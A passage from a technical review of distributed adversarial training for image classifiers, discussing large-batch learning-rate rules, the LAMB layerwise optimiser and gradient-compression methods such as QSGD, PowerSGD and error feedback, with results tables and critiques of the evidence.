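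The assumption fails at the start of training, when the gradient changes quickly from one step to the next. Goyal and colleagues therefore used warm-up, starting with a low learning rate and raising it gradually over the first few epochs. *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* is the standard reference for both techniques. According to *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), networks trained with them on ImageNet lost no accuracy with batches of up to 8,192 images.

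Hoffer and colleagues preferred to multiply the learning rate by √k, which keeps the variance of each update constant, and found that linear scaling worked less well on CIFAR-10. Theory has not settled which rule to use. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, list more than a dozen published rules and find that different derivations lead to conflicting rules for the same optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates). They tested 216 combinations of rules on a language model and 648 on a small image network. Square-root scaling of the learning rate worked best for the image network. For the language model, keeping the learning rate unchanged and increasing the weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, worked best overall, though the best rule varied with batch size.

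The best small-scale evidence on adversarial training comes from Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. They trained two networks against PGD on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels, and kept the number of epochs at 110. The table compares batches of 128 and 512:

| Network | Batch | Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
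| ResNet-18 | 128 | 0.1 | 82.52% | 53.58% |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 0.1 | 83.40% | 50.69% |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 0.4 | 82.16% | 53.36% |
| WRN-34-10 | 128 | 0.1 | 86.07% | 56.60% |
| WRN-34-10 | 512 | 0.1 | 86.29% | 50.17% |
| WRN-34-10 | 512 | 0.4 | 86.47% | 55.49% |

Increasing the batch size without changing the learning rate reduced robust accuracy by 3 to 6 points, while clean accuracy rose slightly. Scaling the learning rate linearly with batch size recovered 92% of the lost robust accuracy for the smaller network and 83% for the larger one, using ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) without a layerwise rule.

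Pang and colleagues found that warm-up made almost no difference, but they tested it only at a batch size of 128, where it has little to correct. Their batches were also far smaller than those used on ImageNet.

### LARS, LAMB and the layerwise rule in DAT

A single learning rate for the whole network becomes a problem when the rate has to be high. The size of the gradient relative to the weights can differ greatly between layers, so a step that changes one layer by a tenth of a percent may overwrite much of another. The layer with the largest gradient relative to its weights then limits the rate for all of them. Layerwise adaptive learning rates remove this limit by making each layer's step proportional to the size of its weights.

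The two best-known methods are LARS (2017) and LAMB (2019), both from You and colleagues. LARS takes its step direction from SGD with momentum, which follows a running average of past gradients. LAMB takes its direction from Adam, which also keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient and divides that parameter's step by the square root of this average, so that parameters with consistently small gradients still move. LARS became the usual choice for very large batches on ImageNet. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (Nado, Shallue and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the winners of two consecutive rounds of MLPerf, a competition for training speed, used LARS with batches of 32,768 and 65,536 images.

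Zhang and colleagues use LAMB in DAT. For layer i at step t, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1,i} \;=\; \theta_{t,i} \;-\; \eta_t\,\tau\big(\|\theta_{t,i}\|\big)\,\frac{u_{t,i}}{\|u_{t,i}\|}$$

Here θₜ,ᵢ is the vector of the layer's weights, uₜ,ᵢ is the update that Adam computes, and ηₜ is the learning rate. ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and τ(‖θₜ,ᵢ‖) is the length of the weights, capped at 10. Dividing uₜ,ᵢ by its length leaves only its direction, so the step always has length ηₜ · τ(‖θₜ,ᵢ‖).

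If a layer's weights have length 5 and the learning rate is 0.01, the layerwise rule gives a step of length 0.05, or 1% of the weights' length, whether the raw direction u has length 0.2 or 20. Without the rule, the step would have length 0.002 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, or 0.04% and 4% of the weights' length. The cap affects only layers with large weights. If the weights have length 40, it reduces the step from 0.4 to 0.1.

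Under this rule, a layer's steps do not get shorter when its gradient does, so only the falling learning rate can make the network converge. A group of parameters that starts at exactly zero also never moves, because a group of length zero gets a step of length zero. The additive parameters in batch normalisation usually start at zero, so a working implementation must either treat them separately or group them with other weights.

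Zhang and colleagues tried initial learning rates from 0.01 to 0.4 for DAT and divided the rate by ten after epochs 20, 25 and 28. For rates above 0.2, they started from a network already warmed up for five epochs. If those epochs were in addition to the 30 training epochs, DAT made up to about 14,600 updates instead of 12,500.

### The ImageNet ablation

To see how much the layerwise rule contributes, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with and without it. All runs lasted 30 epochs with a budget of 2/255, and each figure is the mean of three runs:

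| Attack in training | Batch | Layerwise rule | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 4 steps | 512 | no | 62.70% | 40.38% | 37.46% |
| PGD, 4 steps | 3,072 | no | 57.09% | 34.02% | 30.98% |
| PGD, 4 steps | 3,072 | yes | 63.75% | 38.45% | 36.04% |
| FGSM | 512 | no | 58.99% | 40.78% | 37.18% |
| FGSM | 3,072 | no | 55.04% | 35.03% | 32.16% |
| FGSM | 3,072 | yes | 58.02% | 40.27% | 36.02% |

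The larger batch lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by about 6.5 points for PGD training and 5.0 points for FGSM training. The layerwise rule recovers a little over three quarters of that loss in both cases. With this rule, PGD training has clean accuracy a point higher than on a single machine, but its accuracy is still 1.9 points lower under ten-step PGD and 1.4 points lower under AutoAttack. The gap under ten-step PGD is probably real, since the robust accuracy of DAT-PGD varied by only about 0.5 points between runs. The robust accuracy of DAT-FGSM varied by about 1.5 points, which is more than its remaining gap under either attack.

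FGSM training also needed a different learning rate schedule. The single-machine recipe of Wong and colleagues uses a cyclic learning rate, which rises and falls once over a short run. When Zhang and colleagues tested it with larger batches on CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped sharply. They attribute the drop to large batches providing fewer updates than the cyclic schedule needs. For DAT-FGSM, they therefore lowered the learning rate in steps and stopped training early.

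### How much is due to the layerwise rule?

The ablation shows that DAT works much better than simply distributing the single-machine method, but it is weaker evidence for the layerwise rule itself. The single-machine baseline used SGD with momentum, while DAT used LAMB, which adds layerwise scaling and also replaces the SGD update direction with Adam's. Zhang and colleagues describe the runs without the layerwise rule as a distributed implementation of the ordinary method, which suggests that those runs kept SGD. If so, the recovery in accuracy could come from the layerwise scaling, the Adam direction or both.

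The learning rate may have changed as well. On the single machine, Zhang and colleagues tried SGD rates of up to 0.2 and chose 0.1. Linear scaling to six workers would give 0.6. If the distributed SGD runs used a rate near 0.1, they had the same problem as the uncorrected runs of Pang and colleagues, who recovered most of the lost accuracy by scaling the learning rate alone.

Adam alone probably did not restore the accuracy. When Pang and colleagues replaced SGD with Adam at a batch of 128, the AutoAttack accuracy of their ResNet-18 fell from 48.5% to 44.0%. They tested only one initial learning rate for Adam, so careful tuning might have narrowed the gap, and SGD might not beat Adam with large batches. Still, the result is some evidence that layerwise scaling restored the accuracy. Some caution is warranted because robust accuracy is sensitive to training details. Pang and colleagues found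 that a slightly different weight decay could reduce it by more than seven points, about as much as DAT loses with large batches.

Earlier work had already trained robust ImageNet networks at a larger batch than DAT's, with no layerwise rule at all. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* used SGD with the recipe of Goyal and colleagues, but trained for much longer:

| Run | Batch | Epochs | Weight updates | Optimiser |
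|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, single machine | 512 | 30 | about 75,000 | SGD with momentum |
| *Feature Denoising* | 4,096 | 110 | about 34,000 | large-batch SGD |
| DAT | 3,072 | 30 | about 12,500 | LAMB |

The *Feature Denoising* networks were the most robust on ImageNet at the time, so large batches don't prevent robust training when there are enough updates. But there was no small-batch run for comparison, and the networks may have lost some accuracy that nobody measured. Zhang and colleagues compared this approach directly with DAT-FGSM and found that DAT kept its accuracy better as they added machines. This suggests the layerwise recipe is useful when training runs for few epochs. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effects of LAMB's two ingredients, and a recipe designed for 34,000 updates may need new settings to work with a third as many.

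Nado and colleagues give the best reason for doubt. They tried to match the fastest published LARS result on ImageNet using Nesterov momentum, a slight variant of ordinary SGD with momentum. The LARS result had trained a ResNet-50 to the MLPerf target of 75.9% accuracy in 2,512 updates at a batch size of 32,768. Over 50 runs each, both methods had a median accuracy of 75.97%. LARS reached the target in 35 runs and Nesterov momentum in 34.

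The match took a great deal of tuning. Nado and colleagues searched for new values of the learning rate, momentum, weight decay and several less familiar settings. They also copied tricks from the LARS code that the published papers did not mention, such as exempting the batch-normalisation parameters from weight decay. Nesterov momentum did better when the learning rate rose quadratically during warm-up, while LARS did better with a linear rise. Nado and colleagues found no evidence that LARS handles large batches better than ordinary momentum, though they did not rank the two methods.

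With a looser budget of 6,000 updates, most optimisers performed similarly. Nesterov momentum reached 76.7%, LARS 76.9% and Adam up to 76.4%. LAMB reached 76.3% when plain Adam handled the batch-normalisation and bias parameters, but only 27.3% when the layerwise rule applied to all parameters. For the language model BERT, You and colleagues had reported that Adam performed worse than LAMB at batches beyond 16,384. Nado and colleagues got slightly better results from Adam at a batch of 32,768 than the published LAMB figures. They note that the code for the older Adam runs lacked a standard correction for the first steps and used a faulty learning-rate schedule.

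These results come from ordinary training, so they don't show that tuned SGD would match DAT, whose min-max objective may have a different loss surface. But they make the weak performance of the uncorrected runs poor evidence for the layerwise rule, since layerwise methods had seemed just as necessary for ordinary training until someone tuned the alternatives properly. The ablation lacks an SGD run at a batch of 3,072 with a rescaled and tuned learning rate, which would test whether the rule is needed. It also lacks an Adam run without layerwise scaling, which would separate the effect of that scaling from the effect of Adam within LAMB.

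### Critical batch size and newer optimisers

Even with perfect tuning, doubling the batch halves the number of updates needed to reach a given accuracy only up to a point, called the critical batch size. Beyond it, each doubling saves fewer updates, so training takes more epochs. Nado and colleagues see no strong evidence that large batches lower the best accuracy a network can reach if it trains for long enough. The small gap that remains when DAT uses LAMB suggests that a batch of 3,072 may be slightly above the critical size for robust training in 30 epochs, at least with that optimiser.

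Dang and colleagues show that the choice of optimiser can still matter after thorough tuning. They compared five optimisers on a small language model, retuning each at every batch size. Two of them, SOAP and Shampoo, use more information than Adam about how the parameters within a layer interact. SOAP was best for batches of up to a million tokens (words or parts of words), but at two million Shampoo was best and SOAP fell to third. This result qualifies the conclusion of Nado and colleagues, but it is not evidence for LAMB, which was not among the five. The differences in loss between the leading methods were also small, at most about 0.02.

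They explain this using a simplified model with a bowl-shaped loss. In that model, the right way to scale the learning rate depends on the direction in which the weights move, so no single rule suits every direction. Where noise dominates the gradient, the rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. In sharp directions, where the curvature is high compared with the noise, it should grow almost in proportion to the batch size.

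They then looked for this effect in a real language model with about 85 million weights in its main layers. From several points in a small-batch run, they continued training with a batch 16 times as large, which raised the loss above that of the original run. Next they kept the small-batch updates in only the 768 sharpest directions and used large-batch updates everywhere else. This removed between 35% and 59.5% of the extra loss when they branched off in the first three quarters of training. Keeping small-batch updates in 768 random directions changed the extra loss by at most 3%. The effect disappeared late in training, after the learning rate had fallen.

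Keskar and colleagues also found that the loss around a large-batch solution rises steeply along only about 5% of directions. If a few sharp directions cause most of the problem, a layerwise rule is a fairly coarse remedy, because it sets one step length for a whole layer regardless of curvature. Adversarial training probably changes both the curvature and the noise, so even a rule that works well for ordinary training would need to be tested again there.

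### Adversarial perturbations as an aid to large batches

Adversarial training can also help restore the clean accuracy lost with large batches. Training on perturbed images tends to smooth the loss surface, which might steer a large-batch run away from sharp minima. Keskar and colleagues tried it in 2016 and saw no improvement. *Concurrent Adversarial Learning for Large-Batch Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reported more success with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs with LARS, using the sum of the losses on clean and perturbed images. The network had separate batch-normalisation layers for the two kinds of image, which may explain part of the difference between the two results, since Xie and Yuille had shown how much harm shared layers can do.

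The obstacle was time. Even a one-step attack doubles the number of passes that must run in sequence for each update. The method of Liu and colleagues, ConAdv, gets around this by computing the perturbations from slightly outdated weights:

1. At step t, some processors compute the weight gradient for the current batch, whose perturbed images are already waiting.
2. At the same time, other processors use the current weights θₜ to perturb the images of the next batch.
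3. The weights move to θₜ₊₁, and training continues with the next batch, whose perturbations are now one update out of date.

One update changes the weights only a little, so the old perturbation should still be close to the one that the new weights would give. In the experiments the delay cost nothing measurable. ConAdv had the same accuracy as the version with fresh perturbations at every batch size:

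| Training | Batch 32K | Batch 64K | Batch 96K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.6% | 75.3% | 74.3% |
| Fresh perturbations | 77.3% | 76.2% | 75.3% |
| ConAdv | 77.3% | 76.2% | 75.3% |
| ConAdv with automatic data augmentation | 78.3% | 77.3% | 76.2% |

With enough processors, ConAdv processed 71.3 images per millisecond, compared with 36.1 for fresh perturbations and 75.7 for ordinary training. Data augmentation, which alters training images in fixed ways such as rotation, gave no benefit on its own at a batch of 96K. Combining it with ConAdv raised the network's accuracy above the MLPerf target.

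It is less clear that the perturbations work by leading the network to flatter minima. ConAdv scored 74.6% at a batch of 96K even with the perturbation size set to zero, so about 0.3 points of the one-point gain came from something else in the method. The results for ordinary training also support the view that accuracy falls because the network gets too few updates, at least for extreme batches. As the batch grew from 32K to 96K, training accuracy fell from 82.5% to 78.9%, while the gap between training and test accuracy shrank from 5.9 to 4.6 points. The network was failing to fit its training data, as one would expect after only about 1,200 updates.

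Liu and colleagues report only clean accuracy, so their results do not show whether outdated perturbations are good enough for robust training. The possible reduction in computing time would also be smaller in robust training. The attack on the next batch could overlap with the current weight gradient, but the K passes of a K-step attack would still have to run in order. Each update would therefore take K passes in sequence instead of K + 1, which would reduce computing time by at most a fifth for DAT's four-step attack.

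## What do compressed gradients save, and what do they cost?

On Zhang and colleagues' 1-gigabit network, communication took 898 of the 1,960 seconds in an epoch of DAT-PGD and 859 of the 1,109 seconds in an epoch of DAT-FGSM. Workers can cut this time by sending approximate gradients that use fewer bits. The approximation adds an error to every weight update, so compression is only worthwhile if the model still reaches about the same accuracy in about the same number of steps.

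### The QSGD quantiser

Alistarh, Grubic and colleagues (2016), in *QSGD*, introduced the compression method that DAT uses, a randomised quantiser. It rounds each entry of the gradient to one of a fixed set of evenly spaced levels, and the worker sends the number of the level instead of the entry itself. For a gradient g with d entries and length ‖g‖, the rounded value of entry i is

$$Q(g_i)=\|g\|\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\cdot\xi_i,\qquad \xi_i=\begin{cases}(l+1)/s & \text{with probability } a_i-l\\[2pt] l/s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

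Here s is the number of levels above zero, aᵢ = s|gᵢ|/‖g‖ is the entry's position on the scale of levels, and l is aᵢ rounded down to a whole number.

For example, the gradient (3, −4) has length 5, so with s = 4 the levels are 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and 5. The first entry is two fifths of the way from 2.5 to 3.75, so it becomes 3.75 with probability 0.4 and 2.5 with probability 0.6, which averages 3. The second entry becomes −5 with probability 0.2 and −3.75 with probability 0.8, which averages −4.

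The same holds for any entry. The average level number is l(1 − (aᵢ − l)) + (l + 1)(aᵢ − l), which simplifies to aᵢ, so the average of Q(gᵢ) is gᵢ. This makes Q(gᵢ) an unbiased estimate of gᵢ. Ordinary rounding to the nearest level would turn the 3 into 2.5 every time, and the errors would add up over many steps. The random errors from Q average to zero, so they tend to cancel over steps and workers.

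DAT uses s = 2ᵇ levels, where b is the number of bits for each level number. A worker also sends 32 bits for the length ‖g‖ and one sign bit for each of the gradient's d entries. The total is 32 + d + bd bits, compared with 32d bits for the uncompressed gradient. With b = 8, the worker sends about nine bits per entry, or about 3.6 times fewer bits than without compression.

The noise this adds depends on the number of entries, d. Alistarh and colleagues prove that, with s levels, the expected squared error is at most min(d/s², √d/s) times the squared length of the gradient. This bound also appears as a term in DAT's convergence theorem. For a ResNet-50, √d is about 5,060, so with 256 levels the bound allows an expected squared error of about 20 times the squared length of the gradient.

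The error can be so large because the gap between quantisation levels is much bigger than most entries. If all entries had the same size, each would be ‖g‖/5,060, while the gap is ‖g‖/256, about 20 times as much. The quantiser would turn about 95% of the entries into zero and make the rest about 20 times too large, so the result would be right on average but very noisy. This assumes that Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to the whole gradient at once, as they write it. Quantising each layer separately would give less noise.

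Alistarh and colleagues recommend finer levels when accuracy matters. With about √d levels, the bound falls to one, so the quantiser at most doubles the variance that matters for convergence. Most level numbers are then small, so a code that gives small numbers short codewords can store the gradient in at most 2.8d + 32 bits on average. In ordinary, non-adversarial training on 16 GPUs, their quantiser trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet to full accuracy 1.8 times as fast as 32-bit gradients did.

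### DAT with quantised gradients

In DAT, quantisation can be one-sided or two-sided. In the one-sided version, the workers quantise their local gradients before sending them, but nobody quantises the average. In the two-sided version, a central server collects the quantised gradients, averages them, and quantises the average again before sending it back. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet both ways. Robust accuracy in the table is accuracy under ten-step PGD, and the last column is the reported volume for all machines together:

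| Training | Bits | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Communication per epoch | Data per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAT-PGD | 32 | 63.75% | 38.45% | 898 s | 2,924 MB |
| DAT-PGD | 16 | 61.77% | 38.40% | 850 s | 1,462 MB |
| DAT-PGD | 8 | 56.53% | 37.90% | 592 s | 731 MB |
| DAT-PGD | 8, two-sided | 53.09% | 34.59% | 1,091 s | 244 MB |
| DAT-FGSM | 32 | 58.02% | 40.27% | 859 s | 2,924 MB |
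| DAT-FGSM | 16 | 54.71% | 39.29% | 849 s | 1,462 MB |
| DAT-FGSM | 8 | 50.11% | 36.38% | 594 s | 731 MB |
| DAT-FGSM | 8, two-sided | 48.27% | 33.20% | 1,013 s | 244 MB |

Zhang and colleagues stress that 8-bit DAT-PGD loses only 0.55 points of robust accuracy, but it also loses 7.2 points of clean accuracy. That is more than the 5.6 points lost to the large batch before the layerwise rule corrected the problem. A network classifies an attacked image correctly only if it also classifies the clean image correctly, so most of the new errors are on images where the attack would have succeeded anyway, but they still matter to anyone whose images are mostly clean.

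Compressing the gradients saves a modest amount of time, because sending a quarter of the data still takes two thirds as long. If the computing time stays the same, an epoch gets about 16% shorter with DAT-PGD and about 24% shorter with DAT-FGSM. A faster network saved far more time. On a cluster with NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, communication with 32-bit gradients took 15 seconds per epoch. DAT-PGD's clean accuracy there was 63.43% and its robust accuracy was 38.55%, about the same as on the slow network.

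Two-sided quantisation sends the least data, but it takes the longest and has the lowest accuracy. The low accuracy is unsurprising, because the workers' rounding errors partly cancel when the server averages six gradients, but nothing averages out the server's rounding error. It is probably slow because of the server. The 244 MB in the table matches five quantised gradients going into the server and five coming out, all sharing one link. At 1 gigabit per second, that takes about two seconds per step, or 850 seconds per epoch, not counting encoding.

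With 16-bit gradients, DAT-PGD lost 2.0 points of clean accuracy and DAT-FGSM lost 3.3. Quantisation error seems far too small to explain this, since with 65,536 levels the bound on the squared error is only 0.6% of the gradient's squared length. Chance is also a weak explanation, because moving to the NVLink cluster changed clean accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.4 points. Part of the loss may come from how Zhang and colleagues implemented or tuned the quantised runs. If so, the same problem may also have worsened the 8-bit results.

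Compressing gradients to 8 bits lowers robust accuracy by 3.9 points for DAT-FGSM and 0.55 points for DAT-PGD, while the losses of clean accuracy are similar. Zhang and colleagues did not test the cause of this difference. Noisy weight updates might make the loss less linear within the perturbation budget, which would weaken FGSM's single step more than PGD's repeated steps. Part of the difference may also be chance, since the robust accuracy of DAT-FGSM varied by about 1.5 points between runs.

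Zhang and colleagues tested the quantised networks only against PGD, not AutoAttack. Later tests of gradient compression under adversarial training are hard to find, and there may be none. Most of the evidence below therefore comes from ordinary training and may not carry over to adversarial training.

### Why compressed gradients are hard to add up

A ring all-reduce passes partial sums from worker to worker, which works because the sum of two uncompressed gradients takes up no more space than either of them.

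Many compressed gradients lack this property. Han, Vargaftik and colleagues (2024) describe the problem for quantised gradients in *Beyond Throughput and Compression Ratios*. A four-bit number goes up to 15, but the sum of six such numbers can reach 90, which needs seven bits. The partial sum overflows unless the workers reserve extra bits from the start, which cancels much of the saving from compression. QSGD has another problem because each worker's levels depend on the length of its own gradient, so level 3 on one worker and level 3 on another stand for different values.

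When each worker sends only its largest entries, different workers choose different entries, so the sum has more non-zero values than any one worker sent. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2020) call this problem gradient build-up in *ScaleCom*. If 64 workers each pick 1% of the entries with almost no overlap, nearly two thirds of all positions in the sum are non-zero.

The workers can decompress each partial sum, add to it and compress it again, but this takes time and adds a new rounding error at every hop. The usual alternative is an all-gather, in which every worker receives every other worker's compressed gradient and adds them up itself. QSGD does this by having each processor broadcast its encoded gradient to all the others. The traffic then grows in proportion to the number of workers.

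DAT's quantiser may have saved so little time because the workers exchanged compressed gradients by all-gather, where each worker's whole gradient goes to every other worker, instead of by ring all-reduce. An uncompressed ring makes each of the six workers send 171 MB per step. In an all-gather, each worker would send an 8-bit gradient of about 26 MB to five others, or 128 MB in total, which is only a quarter less. At 16 bits it would send 256 MB, more than in the uncompressed ring. Zhang and colleagues measured a time saving of about a third at 8 bits and almost none at 16. These results look more like an all-gather than a ring with a quarter or half of the data, though the fit isn't exact and encoding time also plays a part. They also describe all-reduce as a case in which every worker acts as a server, which is consistent with an all-gather. With more than about eight workers, the 8-bit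 all-gather would send more data than the uncompressed ring.

### Signs, large entries and low-rank gradients

Quantisation can use fewer than eight bits per entry, and its most drastic form keeps only the sign. In *signSGD* (2018) with majority vote, the server counts the plus and minus signs for each entry and sends back the more common one. Each entry then takes one bit in each direction instead of the usual 32. Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*, used this method to train a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with up to 15 machines on Amazon's cloud. It cut training time by 25%, with slightly worse accuracy on test images.

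However, the sign of a stochastic gradient is a biased estimate of the gradient's direction, and following it can move a weight the wrong way on average. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the gradient for a weight is 4 with probability one quarter and −1 with probability three quarters. The average gradient is 0.25, so the weight should go down, but the sign is negative three times out of four, so sign-based steps push the weight up on average. A majority vote makes this worse, because adding voters makes the wrong sign more likely to win.

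Bernstein and colleagues knew of such examples but argue that they are unrealistic. They prove that sign-based steps converge if the noise in each gradient entry has a single peak and is symmetric around the true value. They found that the noise was close to that shape for three randomly chosen weights of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Averaging over a mini-batch makes this shape more likely. However, three weights in one network are weak evidence, and perturbed images could produce noise with a different shape.

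Sparsification sends only the gradient entries with the largest absolute values, along with their positions. *Deep Gradient Compression* (Lin, 2017) reports that 99.9% of the gradient traffic in ordinary training is redundant. With a warm-up period and a few other additions to training, the method shrank the ResNet-50 gradient from 97 MB to 0.35 MB without losing accuracy. It was meant for 1-gigabit Ethernet, which DAT also used. Nobody seems to have tried it in DAT's setting, where six workers would need only about 14 milliseconds per step to exchange gradients, even with an all-gather, compared with 1.4 seconds for the uncompressed ring.

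Low-rank compression treats the gradient of each layer as a table of numbers, a matrix. Many such matrices are close to the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one, which together have far fewer entries. Vogels, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2019), in *PowerSGD*, compute this product as follows, where M is a worker's gradient matrix for one layer and Q is a narrow matrix left over from the previous step:

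1. Each worker computes P = MQ, and the workers average their P matrices by all-reduce.
2. Each worker makes the columns of P perpendicular to one another and of length one.
3. Each worker computes a new Q = MᵀP, where Mᵀ is M with rows and columns exchanged, and the workers average these by all-reduce as well.
4. Every worker uses PQᵀ as the approximate average gradient and keeps Q for the next step.

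The rank is the number of columns in each of P and Q. For a layer whose gradient has 512 rows and 4,608 columns, M has about 2.4 million entries, while P and Q of rank 2 together have 10,240. Multiplication by the same Q is linear, so averaging the products MQ in an all-reduce gives the same result as multiplying the average M by Q.

Vogels and colleagues compared the families on the same task, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 16 GPUs and a 10-gigabit network. All the compressed runs used error feedback, which carries each step's compression error over to the next:

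| Compression | Test accuracy | Sent per epoch | Works with all-reduce | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 1,023 MB | yes | 312 ms |
| Signs, scaled | 93.9% | 32 MB | no | 429 ms |
| Largest entries | 94.4% | 32 MB | no | 444 ms |
| Random entries | 94.0% | 24 MB | yes | 540 ms |
| Low rank, rank 7 | 94.6% | 24 MB | yes | 285 ms |
| Low rank, rank 2 | 94.4% | 8 MB | yes | 239 ms |

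Three of the compressed methods made training slower than no compression, although they sent only about 3% of the data. Sending signs or the largest entries was slow largely because of the all-gather. Random entries are easy to sum, but picking scattered values out of a large array is slow on a GPU. The low-rank method, PowerSGD, was faster than no compression and just as accurate. However, *From PowerSGD to PowerSGD+* (2025) proves that PowerSGD can fail to converge even with error feedback, and presents a modified version that does converge.

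### Error feedback

Suppose that the true gradient for a weight is 0.4 at every step and that the compressor rounds to the nearest whole number. It sends 0 every time, so the weight never moves. With error feedback, the worker remembers what the rounding removed and adds it to the next gradient:

| Step | Gradient plus carried error | Sent | Error carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
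| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 |

After five steps the worker has sent a total of 2, which is exactly five times 0.4, so all of the information has arrived, though some of it late. The delay does little harm if the gradient changes slowly as the weights move.

Karimireddy and colleagues formalize this for compressors that keep at least a fraction δ of the gradient, in the sense that ‖C(x) − x‖² ≤ (1 − δ)‖x‖², where C(x) is the compressed version of x. They prove that training with error feedback then converges at the same rate as with uncompressed gradients, because δ appears only in a term that shrinks faster than the rest. In experiments by Vogels and colleagues, their rank-2 method with error feedback reached 94.4% test accuracy, while an unbiased rank-2 method without it reached 75.9%, though the two methods also compute their approximations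 differently.

DAT does not use error feedback. Its quantiser is unbiased, so it does not strictly need it, but Karimireddy and colleagues show that unbiased quantisers can benefit too. If the quantiser multiplies the expected squared length of the gradient by up to k, the noise term in the usual convergence bound grows by a factor of k. Dividing the quantised gradient by k and adding error feedback removes that factor from the slowest-decaying term of the bound. For 8-bit DAT, k could be as high as 21. Error feedback introduces an extra term, but it becomes negligible after on the order of k² steps. That is about 440 steps, ignoring constants, and DAT takes about 12,500. Error feedback is therefore worth trying as a way to recover the lost clean accuracy.

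Large batches make gradient compression harder. They need high learning rates, and Chen and colleagues point out that, in an earlier analysis of a simple convex problem, the noise from error feedback grew with the cube of the learning rate. In one of their experiments, a translation model trained with a very large batch on 64 workers diverged when each worker sent only its largest gradient entries with ordinary error feedback.

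*ScaleCom* deals with this by adding only part of each new error to the memory, which smooths out sudden changes. To solve the build-up problem, one worker, chosen in rotation, picks the positions of its largest entries at each step, and all the others send their values at the same positions. An all-reduce can then add the sparse gradients because their positions match. Sharing positions works because the workers draw their images from the same data and so accumulate similar errors. Chen and colleagues report compression of 65 to 400 times on image, language and speech tasks without significant loss of accuracy. Their data sets included ImageNet, which makes the method a good candidate for DAT.

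### Does compression pay on fast networks?

In the most thorough comparison, *On the Utility of Gradient Compression in Distributed Training Systems* (Agarwal, Wang and colleagues, 2021), gradient compression made training faster in only 6 of more than 200 set-ups. The researchers timed three compression methods on a ResNet-50, a ResNet-101 and the language model BERT, with up to 96 GPUs and a network of about 10 gigabits per second. They measured time per step and ignored any loss of accuracy, so the true result would be worse for compression.

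Part of the reason is the time needed to compress and decompress gradients. For a ResNet-50, PowerSGD with rank 4 took 45 milliseconds per step and selecting the largest 1% of entries took 103, while the entire backward pass took about 122. Uncompressed training can also overlap communication with the backward pass, but compression competes with the backward pass for the same processor, and running the two together was slower than running them one after the other.

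Compression is more likely to help on a slow network. For a ResNet-101 on 64 GPUs, Agarwal and colleagues' model of training time predicts that PowerSGD helps when bandwidth is below 8.2 gigabits per second. DAT's network ran at 1 gigabit per second, so compression made sense there. A compressor that takes 45 milliseconds could remove most of a 1.4-second exchange.

Compression also helps less as the batch on each GPU grows. With 96 GPUs, PowerSGD sped up ResNet-101 training by 42.5% at 16 images per GPU and by 25.7% at 32, but slowed it by 6.3% at 64. DAT used about 85 images per GPU. The attack passes can't overlap with communication, but they lengthen each step, so saving the same number of milliseconds reduces the total time by a smaller share. Adversarial training on a fast network is therefore one of the less promising uses of gradient compression.

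The choice of baseline also exaggerates the benefit of compression. Han and colleagues (2024) examined eight earlier systems and found that none had been evaluated against 16-bit floating-point gradients. These are half the size of 32-bit gradients, modern hardware supports them, and an ordinary all-reduce can sum them. In tests on BERT and an image network, 16-bit communication raised the number of steps per second by 36% and 41% with negligible loss of accuracy. PowerSGD with rank 4 had only a modest advantage over this baseline.

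By the same reasoning, sending gradients as 16-bit floating-point numbers in a ring should reduce DAT's communication to about 450 seconds per epoch. The 8-bit quantiser takes 592 seconds, and 16-bit floating point would probably lose much less accuracy. The 16-bit row in DAT's results doesn't test this, because it uses QSGD's quantiser rather than ordinary 16-bit numbers.

Han and colleagues also recommend judging compression by the time needed to reach a stated accuracy rather than by steps per second. When they cut the gradient data for BERT from 8 bits per entry to half a bit by sending fewer entries, each step got faster, but the model took longer to reach a given quality and ended up worse. 8-bit DAT does not reach any clean accuracy target between 57% and 63%, at least within its 30 epochs and learning-rate schedule.

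Recent work concentrates on language models. Agarwal and colleagues mention an early large-scale use, in which PowerSGD was used to train a 12-billion-parameter model too large for a single GPU. *EDGC* (2025) adjusts the compression rank during training, because heavy compression may do more damage early on, while light compression wastes bandwidth once the gradients have stabilized. It reduced communication time by up to 46% and total training time by up to 16%, with similar model quality.

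The strongest recent result comes from Han, Vargaftik and colleagues (2026), in *DynamiQ*, who designed a quantiser for all-reduce. Each worker decompresses the incoming partial sum, adds its own values and compresses the result again in a single GPU operation, which keeps the overhead small. Several features address the weaknesses of the quantiser in DAT:

- Every group of 16 entries has its own scale, so a few large entries no longer force all the others to zero.
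- Blocks with larger gradients get more bits. The workers agree on the allocation beforehand through a small extra all-reduce.
- The workers share random numbers in such a way that when one rounds up, another probably rounds down. If two workers both hold the value ½ and must send 0 or 1, one sends 0 and the other 1, and the sum is exactly right.

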